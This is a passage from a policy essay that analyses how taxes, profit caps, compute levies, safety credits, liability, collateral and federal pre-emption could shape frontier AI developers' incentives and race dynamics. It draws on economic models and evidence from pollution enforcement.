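It is hard to work out how much to charge. Officials can measure a power station's emissions and multiply them by an estimate of the damage per tonne. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts systemic risk from rapid frontier development among the costs that AI shifts onto others, but nobody can measure that risk the way they measure emissions. The disaster hasn't happened, each model differs from the last, and the harm depends on who uses the model and what defences exist by then. Forecasts of catastrophic risk from AI can differ by a factor of 100. For a $1 trillion disaster, a probability of 0.01% implies a tax of $100 million and a probability of 1% implies $10 billion. The smaller tax would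 make no difference to the project in the example, and the larger would take a third of its value.

Officials would also have to allow for benefits that the developer doesn't capture, as with Ramakrishnan's medical chatbot, or the tax would stop developers from building useful models. They could instead tax something they can measure, such as computing power. But that tax wouldn't fall when a developer improved its safeguards, so it would affect the activity level but not the care level.

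### How slowly to adopt a technology that may be disastrous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, offer one of the few formal models of this problem. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would do damage in every sector using it, and some of those sectors couldn't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely, so waiting has value.

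The best path is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up later. In the paper's example, a disaster has a 20% chance of coming and would take 20 years on average to arrive. In that case, half of the affected sectors couldn't switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

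A better technology should spread more slowly, because faster growth also means greater damage in a disaster, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The opposite result holds in sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces.

Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this. With the paper's assumption that a sector starts out equally productive under either technology, the tax as a share of the sector's output is

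**μλη(δ − γ) / (ρ − g)**

where

- *μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming;
- *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive;
- *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back;
- *δ* and *γ* are the yearly damage to society and to the company, as multiples of output;
- *ρ* is the discount rate, 4% in the example;
- *g* is the growth rate of the new technology.

For a sector that would do damage worth four times its output and bear half of that damage itself, the initial tax is 71% of output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the initial tax is 500% of output, which amounts to a ban. Because a 1.2-point difference in forecast growth multiplies the tax by seven, officials would need much better forecasts than anyone has to use the formula literally.

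A uniform tax across sectors generally won't work either, because it delays adoption without changing which sectors adopt first, and these may be the wrong ones. Disinformation, for instance, could be ruinous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe enough can help, and that combining such a ban with a tax works better than either alone.

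The model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes. If they learn mainly by using the technology, they learn less by waiting, and trying it in a few sectors first may be better. The model describes businesses adopting a finished technology, so it supports taxing or restricting risky uses more directly than taxing the training of frontier models, where the danger may arise inside the developer's own test environment.

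### Giving away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. The share would depend on the size of the profits relative to world economic output.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
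| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now above $110 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on roughly its first $110 billion of yearly profit. In the paper's example, a company earning $5 trillion in 2060 would give away $488 billion, or about 10%. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that much, the expected cost as of 2019 was only about $649 million, because the payments were unlikely and decades away.

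The clause would redistribute the proceeds without slowing any company down. This was deliberate, since the proposal required that companies always gain from earning more and that signatories stay competitive with non-signatories. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but the clause needs only a company's consent and could send money abroad. However, companies might use accounting tricks to avoid paying.

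Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a tax on AI companies' excess profits, according to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026). In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel accept that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it, but they warn that the current tax system has trouble taxing windfalls and that any real revenue may be years away.

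### Paying tax in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the largest AI companies' stock and place the shares in a public fund. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at around $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, with about $1,000 going to every American in the first year.

A public fund that owned half of a company would share its losses as well as its profits, so its economic effect would resemble that of the neutral tax in the first row of the earlier table. Investors might still put less money into new projects if they expected Congress to take another half later.

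The bill could affect the pace of AI development by giving the fund seats, and therefore votes, on the companies' boards. Sanders said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But the fund's managers would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, and the two could conflict. Voters would notice if a pause in development halved share prices, because it would also halve a dividend of $350 billion a year.

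Sam Altman told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, and Altman and President Trump later said that the administration was working on a voluntary version. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose academic proposal inspired the bill, expect in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the voluntary version would give the public non-voting stakes or a share of revenue. In that case, it would redistribute some of the proceeds but have little effect on development.

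### Capping the return

A profit cap takes everything above a limit, so it can stop a project that a profit tax would not. Suppose investors can put up $70 billion for a 10% chance of $1 trillion, an expected reward of $100 billion. If a cap limited them to $600 billion, the expected reward would fall to $60 billion and they would not invest. An investor with a chance *p* of success breaks even only if the cap is at least 1/*p* times the investment. A cap of ten times the investment therefore rules out projects with less than a 10% chance of success but not those with better odds, even though a project that is more likely to succeed commercially may be more dangerous to everyone else.

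In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. Investors could still profit on average from any project with more than a 1% chance of reaching the cap. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

A company that has reached its profit cap gains nothing from further sales, which could slow its expansion, or from cutting waste. Caps that allow a fixed percentage return on capital, which American regulators have long used for utilities, are especially risky. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a company under such a cap may buy too much equipment, because more capital entitles it to more profit. A frontier developer could likewise raise its permitted profit by building more data centres.

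### Taxes on computing and usage

If $50 billion of the example's $70 billion went on computing, a 40% tax on computing power would cut the value of the project from $30 billion to $10 billion, and a rate above 60% would stop it. Developers would also look for ways to train equally capable models with less computing, or train them in other countries.

The closest current proposals would tax data centres. Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested a tax of 10% of their gross revenue, and Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the committee that writes tax law, has drafted a similar tax but not yet set a rate (Mayer Brown, *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress*, 2026). If data centres passed the whole of a 10% tax on to their customers, Anthropic could owe up to about $7 billion on top of the $70.7 billion of commitments it must pay by September 2027. That could reduce the number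 of training runs, but it is too small to stop a project with a wide profit margin. The tax would also raise costs for businesses that rent computers for work unrelated to frontier AI.

Usage taxes apply to finished models. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models process, and spend the money on work such as housing construction and child care if AI caused mass unemployment. A tax equal to 10% of revenue would cut the example project's value to $20 billion. This tax works like the profit tax without deductions, so the developer would abandon the project at any rate above 30%.

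Companies already count tokens for billing, which could make a token tax easier to collect. However, Wamhoff and colleagues point out that each developer decides what counts as a token, and that the same prompt can produce different totals in different models. A developer that repackaged 1,000 tokens as 700 would cut its tax by 30% without changing anything else. A tax only on sales to customers would also miss tokens used internally.

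Choi and Connell propose a national sales tax on AI usage, with a rate that an independent body would adjust according to how much unemployment AI caused (reported in TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, 2026). The rate could be negative, which would make the tax a subsidy. The tax would slow adoption when jobs disappeared, but a dangerous model that put nobody out of work would face no extra tax.

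Gordon and Patel point out that any such tax is unlikely to both raise a lot of money and do much to slow AI down, because it brings in little if it sharply reduces AI use. A legislature that comes to depend on the revenue may also become reluctant to approve a pause.

### Tax credits for safety work

According to *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. The paper proposes a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and a power to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Taking back benefits would work much like a fine, and its effect would depend just as heavily on the chance of detection.

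The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets the credit at 25% of qualifying spending. To claim it, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). In the group's example, a developer spends $40 million and gets $10 million, which the group describes as income exempt from tax. That wording matters a great deal because, at a 21% rate, the exemption would save the company only $2.1 million, while a true credit would save the full $10 million.

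A true 25% credit makes $100 million of research cost $75 million. That leads a company to do research worth between $75 million and $100 million to it, but doesn't change its decision about research worth less. The precaution in the section on insurance cost $200 million and was worth $25 million to the developer. Even if it qualified for the credit, it would still cost $150 million. Some of the most important developers have no tax bill, so they would get no immediate benefit unless the government paid the credit in cash.

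Companies would also relabel ordinary research as safety research. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) suggests that tax authorities catch this by demanding detailed records and using industry benchmarks. Even honest companies would struggle to separate safety research from ordinary research, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell.

A credit redirects effort without slowing development, which is part of its political appeal. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends credits partly because they impose no compliance costs. But the fact that credits don't slow development is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks the pace itself is dangerous.

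### Whether lower profits mean less safety

A tax shouldn't much change what a developer spends on safety if the developer cares only about its payoff, even if the tax leaves it with less money. The $1 billion of precautions in the first section saved $2 billion in expected fines and damages, so they were worth buying whether the project made $17 billion or $7 billion. A richer company has no more reason to buy precautions that cost more than they save.

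The objection is stronger for a developer that is running out of cash, since Trout lists financial distress among the conditions that distort how much care a company takes. It also applies to safety research that rivals could copy, because a company may do such research only out of conviction and when it has money to spare.

The amount of safety work a tax would displace depends on what managers cut. If a developer spends 50 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and a $1 billion tax reduces both in proportion, safety loses about $20 million and capabilities about $980 million. The government could use a fiftieth of the revenue to fund the lost safety research, but it couldn't so easily replace monitoring or containment inside the company. Managers under pressure might also cut safety first because it brings in fewer customers. A required minimum of safety work would limit such cuts.

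Leaving more money with the safer company doesn't reliably reduce the risk of a disaster. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen and two co-authors model competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. A subsidy often makes a disaster less likely if it goes to a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than the others, but it can make one more likely if the recipient is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

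## Competition between developers and countries

A developer deciding how careful to be must also guess what its rivals will do. Suppose two firms each choose whether to build a model carefully or rush it out, with these payoffs in billions of dollars.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 15 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A earns 15, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

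If B is careful, A earns 15 by rushing and 10 by taking care. If B rushes, A earns 5 by rushing and 2 by taking care. A therefore rushes whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, each ends up with 5, although each would have earned 10 if both had been careful.

Now suppose the law makes rushing cost a firm an average of $6 billion, for instance through a 50% chance of a $12 billion fine. A firm that rushes then earns an average of $9 billion if its rival is careful and loses an average of $1 billion if its rival also rushes, so being careful is the better choice in both cases. Both firms are careful, neither is fined, and each earns $5 billion more than it did without the law. Firms therefore have a selfish reason to support a rule that binds all of them, which may partly explain why some developers have called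 for a coordinated slowdown.

If the charge applies only to A, A is careful and B still rushes. A's earnings fall from 5 to 2 and B's rise from 5 to 15. The public may gain a little because only one firm is rushing, but B is now more likely than A to win the market.

A charge that applies to both firms but is too small can make only one of them careful. With a $4 billion charge, a firm whose rival is careful earns $11 billion by rushing and $10 billion by being careful. If its rival rushes, it earns $1 billion by rushing and $2 billion by being careful. So one firm rushes and the other holds back, though each would like to be the one that rushes. To make both careful, the charge has to exceed $5 billion, which is what a firm gains, before the charge, from being the only one that rushes.

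The example assumes that the firms choose once, at the same time, and care only about their own payoffs. Firms that compete for years can sometimes keep each other careful by threatening to rush later. Friedman's shared liability would give them another reason to watch one another. Neither the threat nor the liability helps much if the winner of the first race takes most of the market.

### Why more rivals and more information can add danger

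*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

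Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures what the paper calls enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses

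**s = μ/(en)**

or complete safety if that number is above 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk matters to the team only if it wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time, so a larger field makes each team more reckless.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | With 5 teams |
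|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones compensate by cutting safety. When they know everyone's, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team. The leader therefore chooses less safety when a rival is close behind.

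Adding teams can make disaster less likely. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (*μ* = 10), the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging, although a merger of leading developers would probably face objections under competition law.

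In the model, the information that adds danger is about capability, whether a team's own or its rivals'. The result is therefore not an argument against audits and incident reports in general. Competitors learn nothing about capability from a confidential report to a regulator about weak containment, though they might from a public report on the size of the next training run.

The model contains no penalties, but it is easy to add one. Let the team that causes a disaster pay *P*. If nobody knows any team's capability, the safety level becomes

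**s = [P + μ(1 + P)/n] / (e + P)**

With five teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, a penalty as large as the value of success raises safety from 0.4 to 0.9 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%. The penalty has this effect only if every team faces it and could still pay it after a disaster.

All these figures also depend on the assumptions that teams choose safety once, estimate the risk correctly and dislike one another equally. The most important assumption is that one project decides the race. Developers today release a series of models and sell them alongside their competitors' models, which gives a company in second place more reason to be patient.

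### Deploying at a loss because a rival might

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all human cognitive work. In the paper's scenario, two sides each decide whether to deploy first. The winner takes everything, and a failure harms both sides equally, whichever side caused it.

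In this invented example, deployment costs $0.1 trillion and has a 90% chance of going well. A working system is worth $1 trillion, and a failure would do $10 trillion of harm to each side. A side that deploys first expects

**0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = −$0.2 trillion**

while a side that lets its rival deploy expects

**−0.1 × 10 = −$1 trillion**

The side therefore deploys, although it expects to lose $200 billion. The $1 trillion of expected harm appears in both calculations, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the harm from a failure doubled, both results would fall by $1 trillion and the side would still deploy.

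More generally, let *V* be the value of a working system, *I* the cost of deployment, *π* the chance that it goes well and *D* the harm to each side. A side deploys once *V* passes *I/π*, or $0.11 trillion here. Without a rival, it would wait until the project was worth the risk to itself:

**V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π = $1.22 trillion**

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A larger disaster raises only the upper limit, so the region grows. A social planner who counted the harm to both sides would wait even longer, until *V* reached $2.33 trillion.

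The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if this side waits. Suppose the rival would deploy only with probability *r*, and that both sides get nothing if neither deploys. Waiting then costs *r* × $1 trillion, so a side facing a loss of $0.2 trillion from deploying should wait if *r* is below 20%. A 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. A frontier developer's incentive to wait therefore depends on how likely its rival is to deploy, which credible outside restrictions on the rival could change.

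A developer's belief that its system is safer than its rival's makes the race worse. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 90% chance of going well, its rival's has only an 80% chance, and a disaster would do it $10 trillion in harm. Deploying first then seems to reduce its expected harm by $1 trillion (0.1 × $10 trillion), so it would deploy even if the system had no commercial value. Tan calls this perceived benefit the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the feared disaster, so a frightening accident could make such a developer hurry. An accident would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

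### Collateral and shared prizes

Tan considers two such changes. One is a private liability that falls on whoever deploys an unsafe system and not on the rival. Because only the leader pays it, it doesn't cancel out. The leader now deploys when

**V = [I + (1 − π) × liability]/π**

The leader's threshold equals the planner's when the liability is 2*D*, because the planner counts the harm *D* once for each side. The rule assumes two identical sides, a winner who takes everything and a government that knows *D*.

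The second change gives the loser a share *S* of the prize, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. With an equal split, neither side gains by going first. In the example, a 48% share for the loser is enough to match the planner's threshold.

| Rule | Value at which a side deploys |
|---|---|
| None | $0.11 trillion |
| Liability of $1 trillion | $0.22 trillion |
| 30% of the prize to the loser | $0.28 trillion |
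| Both of these | $0.56 trillion |
| Liability of $20 trillion (2*D*) | $2.33 trillion |
| 48% of the prize to the loser | $2.33 trillion |

The two measures multiply each other's effect, which supports Tan's advice to combine them. They also differ in a way that the 2*D* rule does not show. Under the $20 trillion liability, a side with a system worth $2.4 trillion would still deploy at a private loss because it still fears a disaster caused by its rival, whereas under the 48% share it would deploy only when it expected a gain.

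Tan proposes that developers post collateral before deployment, because a disaster might leave nobody alive to collect damages. They would post it either with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond held by a separate legal entity. A developer would get the money back if it deployed safely, but would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

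This trigger doesn't quite match Tan's formula, which charges the leader only if the system fails. If forfeiture is certain for every uncertified deployment, the collateral needed falls from 2*D* to 2(1 − *π*)*D*. In the example that is $2 trillion, a tenth as much but still about Anthropic's whole market value. If Anthropic posted the $216 billion of cash and investments described earlier and forfeited it only on failure, the threshold would rise from $0.11 trillion to just $0.135 trillion. Tan concedes that full collateral is impossible for the worst disasters and says his results show the direction of the effect. Collateral looks more practical for harms a company could survive, though it also ties up money that a careful developer could spend elsewhere.

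Forfeiture for lack of a certificate works only if certifiers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones and developers can't pick the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal also depends on the second condition.

Tan presents the windfall clause as a way to share the prize, but the clause would give away only about a tenth of even a $5 trillion profit, and a rival developer's shareholders would have no claim to that money. Prize-sharing might suit countries better, since each government could expect benefits for its citizens. But the loser would have to trust the winner to pay, and in Tan's model the winner dominates the loser in every field.

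Tan also considers outside audits and monitoring of computing power. If monitoring showed that the rival was years from deployment, the leader could wait until its system was safe enough. Once both sides were close to deployment, the same information could start a rush to deploy, because the one behind would know it was about to lose.

### Rules that follow the customer

The two sides in Tan's model could be companies, but he mostly has the United States and China in mind, and no authority can demand collateral from both. One country's penalty can therefore resemble the $6 billion charge that applied only to firm A. How closely depends on whom the law covers.

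A law can apply to companies that develop models in a country or to companies that sell them there. The EU AI Act takes the second approach, covering providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they trained them. A developer that moved from California to Singapore would still have the same duties when it sold models in Europe, and so would a Chinese competitor.

Developers can avoid a rule tied to sales only by giving up the customers it covers. In the earlier example, the EU accounted for $2.2 billion of a model's yearly revenue. If serving those customers cost nothing, the developer would comply with a rule that cost it $1 billion a year and leave if the rule cost $3 billion. It might also keep selling there but withhold certain features, as some technology companies have done. A rule tied to sales gives a government laboratory with no customers much less reason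 to comply.

An international agreement would close more of these gaps. The EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen is raising the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, but it would take time.

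### The argument about China

The Trump administration cites competition with China as a reason to regulate AI less. Its December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

The one-sided charge gives this argument some support. If American rules slowed every American developer and a reckless Chinese one then won, the rules could leave the world less safe. But this conclusion depends on three claims that the order doesn't establish: that the rules would cost enough to change who wins, that the Chinese developer would be less careful, and that being first would settle the contest. The state fines described earlier are far too small to decide such a race by themselves. Chinese developers also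 face restrictions, because China has its own approval rules for generative AI services.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead allows the leading developer to be safer. If *e* = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. A rule that shortened the lead by 0.2 would reduce that level to 0.4, unless the rule itself required a higher one. Restricting the rival's computing power could extend the lead and allow the leader to take more care.

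Recent American policy on China's access to chips has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted shipments of its model, the H200. In November the department addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A proposed law, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

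Even strict chip controls would leave an American leader with American rivals. If OpenAI is two months ahead of Anthropic and a year ahead of any Chinese developer, the two-month lead determines how careful it thinks it can be. Doubling the lead over China wouldn't change that. A domestic rule that delayed both American companies by two months would keep them in the same order and use up only a sixth of the lead over China. The case for regulating all American developers together therefore weakens as the foreign rival catches up.

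### Whether companies and money actually move

A developer should move to a country with laxer rules if it would save more there than the move would cost. Suppose moving its staff and laboratories costs $5 billion, mostly from delays and departing researchers. A reporting law that costs $100 million a year would have to last 50 years to justify the move. A rule that caused a three-month delay every year, costing $2.7 billion each time, would justify the move in about two years, unless the rule also covered products developed abroad.

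Companies have often threatened to leave California. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reports that technology companies told politicians they would leave unless restrictive AI rules were dropped, and that some politicians weakened or abandoned their bills. One bill would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. According to PYMNTS, companies warned that it would drive investment and even headquarters out of the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after both chambers had passed it by wide margins. Threats to leave can therefore influence legislation even if no company moves, and legislators who give in don't learn whether the companies would have left.

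There is less evidence that companies actually relocate. In Colorado, more than 300 business leaders argued that regulation was driving companies away, and a chamber of commerce report linked 98 companies to jobs the state had lost since 2019, either because companies relocated or because the state failed to attract them. Governor Jared Polis replied that "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, PYMNTS reports. The count starts five years before Colorado passed its AI law, so it can't show what that law did.

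Some well-known departures from California had more to do with tax. heise online's *Missing Link* reports that Google's founders moved numerous companies to Nevada and Florida, and that Peter Thiel moved his investment firm to Miami, as Californians debated a wealth tax on billionaires. The founders' companies managed things like yachts and an airport terminal, and re-registering such a company is much easier than moving a thousand researchers. The Daily Economy's *Why California Is Bleeding Tech Jobs*, an opinion piece critical of the state, accepts that California still leads in early-stage venture capital but argues that companies increasingly hire elsewhere as they grow.

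Frontier developers have stayed concentrated in California, where Mintz (2025), a law firm, counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's industry still attracted the $366 billion of venture capital mentioned earlier. This is good evidence that a disclosure law with $1 million fines doesn't drive developers out. It is weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that could delay a release by months, because California hasn't imposed one.

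The concentration also extends the reach of state law. Brookings, a think tank, argues that SB 53 has in effect become a national standard because most major developers operate in California. It also reports a worry that developers could avoid the law without leaving California, by keeping training runs just below 10²⁶ computing operations or revenue below $500 million. The largest developers' revenue is far above that limit, and they couldn't cut it that much without great cost.

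Frontier developers would find it harder to leave the United States than to leave a single state. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could use existing export controls to block a developer's departure, and probably would. If so, American companies have little chance of escaping a strict federal law by relocating. New investment could still go to laboratories that foreigners start abroad, but that shift would be slower and harder to measure.

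### Federal attempts to override state laws

If federal law pre-empted, or overrode, state laws on AI, developers would face one set of rules throughout the country, and states would have less reason to weaken their laws for fear of losing companies to their neighbours. The effect on developers' incentives would depend on how strict the federal rules were.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December the president tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, and asked agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants.

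The order doesn't repeal any state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the power to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Commission sought comment on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's is pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation.

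Pressure on legislators may have done more than legal argument to block or weaken state AI legislation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill failed in the Senate after a House committee had supported it without dissent. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. Industry had been lobbying against the Colorado law for months, so the federal suit was at most part of the reason. California, New York and Illinois kept or passed their frontier laws anyway.

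The Justice Department has since merged its AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the old group's open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force focuses mainly on criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. It also coordinates the department's civil AI lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Challenges to state laws could therefore continue.

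Congress could settle the matter by statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the House discussion draft mentioned earlier, which would block state laws for three years. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

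In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that states could exceed them. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the change. A floor would prevent states from attracting developers with weaker rules than the federal ones, while a ceiling would prevent them from demanding an audit if Congress hadn't. In the two-firm example, replacing state charges of $6 billion with a federal charge of $4 billion would lead one firm to start rushing again.

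The FRONTIER Act would also preserve generally applicable law. That probably includes the unfair competition and public nuisance claims in California's suit against OpenAI, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A developer could therefore be exempt from a state's audit rule but still be sued by that state's Attorney General over the same weak containment.

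Industry's main objection to a floor is that companies might still have to follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a panel on 1 December that conflicting requirements fall hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on its own assumption that AI would spread faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas only a handful of large companies train models above the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and they can afford to follow several reporting laws.

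Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel that even a three-year block was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Uncertainty about whether Congress will block state laws may already weaken them. If a developer sees a 40% chance that Congress will void a state penalty before the state can collect it, the expected penalty is 40% lower even before Congress acts.

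## Evidence from pollution, workplace safety and product liability

Economists have spent decades studying how firms respond to fines, inspections and customer lawsuits. Most of this research covers factories and medical products. Regulators inspect and punish the worst firms most, so simply comparing punished firms with others can make penalties look useless or even harmful. The best studies avoid this problem by comparing firms that were treated differently because of chance or an arbitrary rule, or by following the same firms over time.

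### How a penalty on one firm affects the others

In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had to measure two common water pollutants and report the results monthly to one of 23 authorities, most of them state agencies. Shimshack and Ward asked whether fining one mill changed the chance that any mill under the same regulator would exceed its limits in the following year.

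In an average month, a little over 2% of the mills broke a limit. After a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Nearly all of that fall was shared by every mill, and the extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated reduction ranged from 31% to 75% between states. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimated regression coefficient to one and a half times it, so the true effect could be considerably smaller than two-thirds but is very unlikely to be zero. By the second year the estimated reduction was 27%, which could be due to chance.

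The fines were small and rare. Regulators imposed 24 fines for 423 violations, and the average fine was $48,000, or $24,000 without the largest, which was $600,000. Mills therefore paid about $2,700 per violation on average, which under Becker's condition would deter only violations worth less than that. They probably responded so strongly because each fine showed that the regulator was willing to punish. A fine can also bring bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator. Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect. One more inspection reduced violations, but by much less than one more fine.

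A 1% larger fine was associated with a 0.11% lower chance of a violation, so doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%. But that estimate comes mostly from comparing cases with a recent fine to cases without one, so it is weak evidence about very large fines.

A fine on one AI developer would affect the others in the same way only if they were unsure how strict the regulator is. They probably are in the EU, where the Commission doesn't seem to have fined anyone yet under its rules for general-purpose models. Suppose developers see a 5% chance that the Commission would punish a violation with the $0.98 billion maximum from the earlier example, and a first fine raises their estimate to 30%. The expected fine rises from $49 million to $294 million. That would deter many minor violations, but not one worth $500 million to the developer.

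The rivals must also believe that the regulator would catch them. Mill employees could go to prison for falsifying a report, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. Regulators therefore saw most violations, and the main uncertainty was whether they would punish the mills. An AI developer that saw a competitor fined would learn that the regulator punishes the violations it finds, but could still expect to hide that it had skipped a test.

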